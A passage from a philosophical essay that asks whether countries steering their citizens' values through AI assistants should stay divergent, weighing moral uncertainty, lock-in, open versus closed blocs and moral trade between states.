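Blocs with different values may also fight each other. Amélie Rorty, in *Advantages of Moral Diversity*, thinks we benefit from living among people whose priorities differ from ours, but that unchecked moral diversity can lead to chaos and conflict. Shared principles normally limit such conflicts, and steering may leave A and B with fewer principles in common.

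The prospect of lock-in makes conflict more likely. If B's government believes that whoever first builds AGI can impose its values for ever, it has a strong reason to build it before A does. MacAskill warns that governments in such a race might skimp on safety precautions or use military force to stay ahead. Even a sincere official in B may conclude that it would be reckless to come second, if the official expects A to keep hens in cages for ever.

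How much this weakens the insurance depends on how good the insurance was to begin with. Suppose that having several blocs creates a 10% chance of a war that destroys everything of value, and that a single set of values would avoid this risk. With five independent blocs and a 50% chance of learning, the expected share falls from 44% to 39%, still far better than the single set's 20%. If the blocs amount to only two and have a 10% chance of learning, it falls from about 22% to just over 19%, slightly worse than the single set's 20%.

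A war might also leave one bloc in charge of everybody. Forethought thinks this could happen even without a close contest, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn one country's small lead into a decisive one. Divergence would then end in a single set of values, and it would matter a great deal who won.

If each of the five blocs is equally likely to win, the expected share is again 20%. MacAskill sees no reason why people with the right moral views should be more likely to win a contest of force. They may be at a disadvantage, because they may refuse to bomb cities or cut corners on safety. If a bloc with the right values is half as likely to win as a bloc with the wrong ones, the expected share is about 12%. If it is twice as likely to win, perhaps because people trust it and want to ally with it, the expected share is about 30%.

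An obvious response is to set up an international body strong enough to keep the peace between blocs. But the world would then have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". Hanson thinks such a body is more dangerous than MacAskill realises, because if it were powerful enough to stop countries competing, it might also be powerful enough to impose its own values. He suspects that many people like the idea only because they fear their values would lose an open competition.

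Narrow agreements seem safer than a general authority. A and B could promise not to attack each other and to let inspectors check their most powerful AI systems, without agreeing about parents or hens. MacAskill suggests that AIs could one day enforce such treaties, if each side could examine the other's systems well enough to know what they would do. But a treaty that permanently protected both governments from foreign interference might also permanently protect A's cages, so an expiry date would be useful too.

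### What an anti-realist could be insuring against

For a realist, the 20% is the chance that a bloc's values match moral facts. An anti-realist can't mean that, but she may still worry about a mistake. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection.

An idealised subjectivist in B can therefore use the same calculation. She doesn't know whether she would still care about hens after reflecting well, so she can't be sure that B's values are right by her own standard. If B's values prevailed everywhere and she would have rejected them on reflection, everything would be lost by that standard, so she has some reason to want other blocs to exist.

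But each person now has her own figures. A farmer in A might reach different preferences after reflecting just as well, so a world that is 80% right by her standard could be 80% wrong by his. If reflection leads people to very different values, the chance that any bloc ends up with the values she would favour may be far below 20%.

Learning from another bloc is also harder to justify. If B reaches the values that a particular woman there would endorse on reflection, that gives people in A no reason to adopt them unless they would endorse them too. Where new facts wouldn't change their minds, she should rely more on trade than on persuasion, so it is especially important to her that the blocs can bargain without threatening each other.

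Other anti-realists would describe the risk differently. A relativist might worry that a single worldwide morality would fit some communities badly by their own standards. She could see the blocs as a way for each community to keep a morality that suits it, provided its own government isn't replacing that morality. An expressivist who says "I might be wrong about hens" can mean that better information or a more careful look might change her attitude in a way she would now respect. She can want the world to keep that possibility open. An error theorist thinks no bloc can have the right values, but she can still want to avoid a future she would hate.

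The simplest kind of subjectivist has the least reason to want divergence as insurance. If what is good is just what he prefers now, he can be wrong about the facts but not about his basic values. By that standard, a father in bloc A who wants children everywhere to obey their parents gains nothing from bloc B teaching them otherwise. He might accept B's existence to avoid a war, or because A might lose one, but not because B might turn out to be right.

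## Reaching a verdict when unsure which view of morality is true

Few people are certain whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. A voter in B may find realism slightly more plausible than its rivals and still have to decide whether her government should block A's assistants. If the views she takes seriously favour the same policy, she can decide without first settling which view is true.

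On nearly every view of morality, it is better for countries A and B to hold different values, while their people can hear each other's arguments, move and change course, than for the two countries to shut each other out or for one set of values to prevail everywhere. The case for allowing such differences is stronger for duties to parents than for the treatment of hens.

### Acting on the likeliest view, or weighing them all

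The voter could act on the view she thinks is most likely to be true. This is easy, but she may end up acting on a view she thinks is probably false. If she gives realism a 40% chance of being true, idealised subjectivism 35% and relativism 25%, for example, she would act as a realist. She would also ignore how much is at stake under each view.

Her other main option is to weigh the views by her *credence* in each, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. She scores each policy on each view, multiplies each score by her credence in that view and adds up the results for each policy. *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, gives the example of Kate, who is 80% confident in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% confident in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to people in extreme poverty. It seems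 right for Kate to donate, because keeping the money if Singer is right would be much worse than giving it away if he is wrong. A view with a credence of 10% can outweigh one with 90% if the gap between the policies' scores is more than nine times as large on the less likely view.

Some philosophers worry that a very unlikely theory could then determine the verdict if it makes the stakes high enough. The book replies with an example from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded from this that destroying the planet was less bad than they had thought. The book agrees that it is troubling when a tiny chance of a huge outcome settles a decision, but treats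 this as a problem for all decisions under uncertainty, not just moral ones.

Finding a common scale for the views is harder. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested starting from a difference in value on which two theories agree. *Moral Uncertainty* shows why this fails. Suppose two sixteen-year-olds will each live nine more years if someone saves them. One theory counts years of life equally, so each rescue is worth 9. Another gives more weight to people who have had less, by taking the square root of the years each person lives, so each rescue is worth √25 − √16, or 1. Both theories agree that saving two people is worth twice as much as saving one, and we could use that agreement to set an exchange rate of 9 to 1. But if the two people are 64, the second theory values each rescue at √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the same method gives a rate of about 17 to 1, when a fixed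 scale can have only one rate.

The voter will therefore have to judge for herself how much a point on one view is worth on another. But if every view ranks the same policy first, that judgment makes no difference to her choice.

### Is more at stake if realism is true?

She might also give realism more weight than its probability alone justifies, because more would be at stake if it were true. The usual source for this idea is Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, though his argument is narrower. Ross thinks that when we decide which theory to act on, we should consider each theory's "disparity" as well as its probability. A theory's disparity is the value it assigns to the option it ranks best, minus the average value it assigns to the others. If a theory values three policies at 90, 50 and 30, its disparity is 50.

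Nihilism, on which no action is better or worse than any other, gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Ross concludes that we should reject it as a basis for action, however probable it is. Someone who is 95% sure that nothing matters can base her decisions on the possibility that something does, since she loses nothing by doing so.

MacAskill disagrees in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), arguing that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. He also sees a problem for anyone who weighs views by credence. If nihilism is true, a policy's value is undefined rather than zero. A sum that includes an undefined term is undefined, so even a 1% credence in nihilism would leave every policy without an expected value.

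One way round this is to compare the policies without adding up their values. O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, points out that one option can *dominate* another, meaning that it is better in some situations and no worse in any. If opening B's borders to foreign assistants is better on every view on which anything matters, it is no worse if nothing matters. The voter can then ignore nihilism, but only because all her other views favour opening the borders.

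O'Neill mainly argues against a related wager by Kahane, who claimed that it is safer to believe that some things matter. The philosopher Martin Peterson objected that our moral beliefs may be badly wrong, in which case acting on them could be worse than believing in nothing. This is like the objection to Pascal's wager that there might be a different god, who punishes Christians. The worry is serious when governments steer people, because an official in A who is sure that obedience is a duty might decide that realism deserves extra weight and then promote obedience more forcefully, even though it may not be a duty.

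Even if Ross's argument works, it gives no reason to discount idealised subjectivism or the kind of relativism that ties moral truth to a community's standards, because some policies are better than others on both views. Giving realism priority over them as well requires the further claim that things matter much less if there are no objective moral facts.

Lukas Gloor, who has defended anti-realism at length, replies that this claim begs the question, because there is no neutral position from which to say that a loss on one view is bigger than a loss on the other. An anti-realist can regard failing at what she cares about most as a catastrophe. If she has spent her life getting hens out of cages and then sees every cage fill up again, she won't think it a minor setback just because no moral fact condemns it.

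Gloor also doubts that most people who want to do what is objectively best would want to do it no matter what it was. If they learned that it meant collecting pebbles, they would probably lose interest. He thinks the extra weight makes sense only for someone who cares above all about following objective reasons. He has met two people who said they cared about this most.

His reply to the general claim seems right, but a particular person may still have more at stake if realism is true. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill says this is roughly true of him. He expects that he would care more about cosmic-scale outcomes if humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to reach the same moral view, and that his values would otherwise be closer to common sense. The essay calls this a debatable reason for focusing on the possibility that they would reach the same view. The reason depends on his own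 preferences, so it doesn't apply to someone who would care just as much about hens either way.

### Ranking three arrangements for A and B

A and B could arrange their relations in many ways, but it is enough to compare three:

1. One worldwide set of values. Every country's assistants promote the same values, and these are equally likely to be A's or B's.
2. Closed blocs. A and B each promote their own values, block the other's assistants and make it hard to leave.
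3. Open blocs. Each government still favours its own assistants, but people can consult others and move abroad, and every restriction lapses unless the government renews it.

On duties to parents, a realist who thinks there are several good ways to balance loyalty and independence will rank open blocs first and a single set of values last. Closed blocs preserve both customs but trap some people in the one that doesn't suit them, while a single set of values eliminates one custom. If she thinks only one custom is right but doesn't know which, closed blocs and a single set give people the same average chance of living by the right one. Open blocs still rank first, as long as people who can compare the two customs are more likely to find the right one.

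For a relativist, a single set of values is clearly worst, because it would fit at least one of the communities badly. Open blocs rank slightly above closed ones. If A opens up, so many daughters may leave that fathers can no longer count on the custom they planned their old age around. But half of A's adults rejected obedience when the steering began, so closing the country protects the government's rule more than it protects a shared morality.

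An idealised subjectivist has the strongest reason to prefer open blocs. To find out what she would favour after reflecting well, a daughter in A needs to hear the arguments for leaving and learn how daughters live in B. The other two arrangements would hide both from her.

The views disagree more about the hens. A realist who thinks there is an even chance that the hens' suffering matters should expect closed blocs and a single set of values to do equally well on average. Open blocs do better if contact tends to move people towards the truth, and worse if it tends to move them away. For example, if B lets in A's eggs along with A's assistants, cheap imports might drive B's cage-free farms out of business.

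A relativist who judges each country by its own standards may prefer closed blocs here. If Harman is right, most people in A have no moral duty to spare hens, so keeping them in cages violates no moral rule that applies to those people. By A's present standards, campaigners from B would only make eggs more expensive. A relativist who judges A's farms by B's standards will disagree. This is awkward for relativists, since hens have no moral standards of their own and the ranking depends on whose standards are used.

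An idealised subjectivist again ranks open blocs first. The shopper in A may not know whether he would care about hens on reflection, and he is more likely to find out if someone can tell him what happens in the sheds. But if he wouldn't care, this view doesn't protect the hens from him.

### Putting numbers on the verdict

The table scores each arrangement from 0 to 100 on each view. The scores and credences are illustrative. For a realist, a higher score means that people treat parents or hens more nearly as morality requires. For a relativist, it means that people in each country live more fully by the standards they share. For an idealised subjectivist, it means that people live more as they would choose to after reflecting well.

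| Question | View and credence | One set of values | Closed blocs | Open blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Realism, 50% | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Parents | Relativism, 20% | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Parents | Idealised subjectivism, 30% | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Parents | All three, weighted by credence | 33 | 49 | 78 |
| Hens | Realism, 50% | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Hens | Relativism, 20% | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Hens | Idealised subjectivism, 30% | 40 | 40 | 65 |
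| Hens | All three, weighted by credence | 45 | 51 | 64 |

For example, open blocs score 0.5 × 65 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 65 on hens, which is 64. Error theory and expressivism aren't in the table because neither ranks policies. An expressivist in B who hates cages would probably choose whichever arrangement led to the fewest cages.

A and B, as first described, are close to closed blocs because each government licenses only the assistants it prefers. Their divergence is therefore harmful compared with open blocs, largely because closed blocs keep people away from other views. It isn't clearly harmful compared with one set of values everywhere. Closed blocs do better than a single set of values on parents, and slightly better on hens, though the advantage on hens comes entirely from the relativist's scores.

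The difference over parents does little harm in itself. It mostly harms people who would choose differently if they could, such as a daughter in A who would take the job, or a father in B who would have liked A's customs. They would lose much less if the two countries were open.

The hens in A are worse off. If their suffering matters, A's values harm them, and B's better values don't help them until people in B can persuade or pay people in A to treat them better. Opening the blocs makes this more likely, but it could take decades, while hens stay in cages. Open blocs score 65, which makes them the best of the three arrangements for hens, though still not a good one.

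### What would change the verdict

No change in the credences would alter the verdict on parents, because open blocs come first on all three views. The verdict on hens is less secure. Changing one figure at a time has these effects:

| Change | Arrangement that now comes first for hens |
|---|---|
| Credence in relativism rises above about 65% | Closed blocs |
| The single set of values has more than an 88% chance of being right about hens | One set of values |
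| Contact spreads A's view, cutting the realist's score for open blocs below 39 | Closed blocs |
| Having separate blocs creates more than a 30% chance of a war that destroys everything | One set of values |

(The first row keeps the other two credences in the same proportion. The last assumes that a single set of values carries no risk of war.)

A voter can usually judge the case without settling the metaethics first. On the issue of hens, open blocs beat closed ones by 13 points. Open blocs still win if she makes realism's scores count ten times as much, and they win by 5.5 points if she ignores realism completely. Ross and Gloor could therefore disagree completely about giving realism extra weight and still recommend the same policy to her.

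The choice of method does matter if the voter is fairly confident about hens. Suppose the single set of values has an 80% chance of being right, so a realist scores it at 80 for hens. If the voter acts on the view she finds most likely, realism, she chooses the single set. If she weights the three views by how likely she thinks each one is, she chooses open blocs, by 64 points to 60. If she also multiplies realism's scores by just over one and a half, she switches back to the single set.

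Before acting on her 80% confidence, she should ask how much of it came from B's assistants. And if she helps set up a system that can impose one set of values on everyone, someone else may choose those values.

### Keeping the benefits and cutting the harms

The insurance argument is a reason to think most of the benefit of having several blocs comes from learning, so a government that wants the benefit has to let people learn. It can do this while still promoting its own values.

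Allowing access to foreign models would probably help the most while requiring the least change from A's government. The government could still provide its own assistant for free and teach with it in schools, as long as people could also use others. The daughter could then get a second opinion without leaving her father. But models are trained on much of the same text, some of it from governments, so she might consult five assistants and get nearly the same answer from each. A's government might also fear that B would use its assistants to steer people in A. It could address this by requiring foreign companies to disclose who chose their assistants' values, and it would be good to apply the same rule to its own assistant.

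Freedom to leave helps people whose government won't change, though many who most need it have a parent to look after or can't afford to go. It also puts some pressure on the government, which has to consider why its nurses and engineers are moving to B.

Limits on how permanent the steering can be matter most for the hens, who depend on people changing their minds, which can take generations. Licences could expire, courts could refuse to let a ministry write a contested moral view into the constitution, and developers could train each new model on a wider range of text than just the last model's answers. A government could also publish how its assistant affects people's views, then ask them whether they endorse that influence.

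None of these measures is much use alone. If A's government lets people use B's assistants for five years and then bans them permanently, that may be too short to matter. Expiry dates also do little if nobody in A has heard a reason to let the policy expire.

These measures fit into a wider plan, MacAskill's proposal to aim for *viatopia*, a world that can still reach a very good future. He contrasts it with two other approaches. One is to describe an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations, and ours probably would too. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks this gives too little guidance if superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, brings many huge problems at once. A society might then have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser first.

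The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for similar goods for whole societies. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants better arguments to win out over time, many futures to stay possible, and people to reflect on their values.

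Following this advice sometimes differs from solving problems one by one. Suppose A's assistants set off angry protests in B by calling its farm laws absurd. Blocking the assistants would solve the immediate problem, but a minister who followed MacAskill would hesitate, because it would also make it harder for people in B to discover whether they were wrong.

Realists and anti-realists can both accept most of the list. A realist wants society to be able to find the moral truth, and an idealised subjectivist wants people to be able to discover what they would favour on reflection. But nothing on the list ensures that anyone will represent the hens' interests. State A could become rich, peaceful and thoughtful while its people kept reflecting from a starting point that gives animals no weight.

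### Moral trade

People in B may be able to help the hens in A without persuading anybody. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade* gives the example of Paul, who agrees to become a vegetarian if Greg gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity. Each thinks the other's change does more good than his own sacrifice does harm. Kaufman's *Ethics trading* (2015) describes a real but very small trade, in which he sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten and a vegan friend has some cheese in exchange.

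A and B could do the same with the two questions they disagree on. Suppose B wants A to close cages that hold 10 million hens, and A wants B to give workers paid leave to look after their parents. Each country uses its own values to count its gains and losses in points.

- Closing the cages costs A 4 points in dearer eggs and is worth 9 points to B.
- The leave costs B 3 points in taxes and is worth 8 points to A.

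If they do both, A gains 4 points overall and B gains 6. Neither has to admit that the other is right, and both gain whether or not realism is true.

This bargain works because the two countries care most about different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with similar views may have less to trade. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, neither can offer the other much. Each could gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Similarly, A and B would probably gain little from a bargain about obedience alone, since whatever pleased A would mostly displease B.

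Gains are also easier to reach if people's aims are easy to satisfy. If people in B only want A's cages gone, A can remove them once and keep everything else it values. But if they want as many happy animals as possible, they will go on competing with A for land and money after the cages are gone.

*Counterfactual Trust* (2014) notes that each side has to trust the other to keep its promise. A could close the cages that inspectors visit and build new ones elsewhere. B might have planned to introduce the leave anyway, in which case A would have gained nothing from the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could find bargains that people would miss and make contracts much easier to enforce.

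Trade also helps only those who have something to offer. If A's ministry makes every decision, the fifth of adults in A who care about hens can't bargain with anybody. They might do no better under majority rule, because the majority could ban something that matters a great deal to them and little to the majority. The hens have nothing to offer, so they depend on people in B who care about them and can pay.

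### When threats destroy the gains

Once A knows how much B cares about hens, A can also use this against B. Suppose A threatens to put another 10 million hens in cages unless B introduces the leave and gets nothing in return. B would lose 9 points if A did this and only 3 by giving in, so it may well give in, even though it would have gained 6 points from an honest bargain. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, 10 million more hens go into cages, which A may not even have wanted.

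Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example, in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals to extort resources from Bob. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. They add that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

Suppose negotiations between A and B end either in the bargain, which gains B 6 points, or in A carrying out its threat, which loses B 9. B should expect to gain from negotiating only if the chance of A carrying out the threat is below 40%. But many people think causing suffering is worse than preventing the same amount is good. If B counts the extra caged hens three times as heavily, it loses 27 points when A carries out the threat, so it should expect to gain only if the chance is below about 18%. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill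 think even a small risk of people carrying out threats could remove most of the value of a world full of moral trade.

They aren't sure that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. They also say they haven't studied the problem closely. Little public research exists, partly because publishing it might teach people how to make threats.

Closing the blocs wouldn't protect B, because A can threaten its own hens whether or not the two countries share assistants. A treaty might do more. A and B could agree never to pay each other to close cages built after a set date, so that A would gain nothing by building more just to be paid to close them. B could also say in advance that it will pay for improvements but never to stop a threat, and then keep to this the first time A tests it. That would be hard, because some of the hens might suffer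 as a result.
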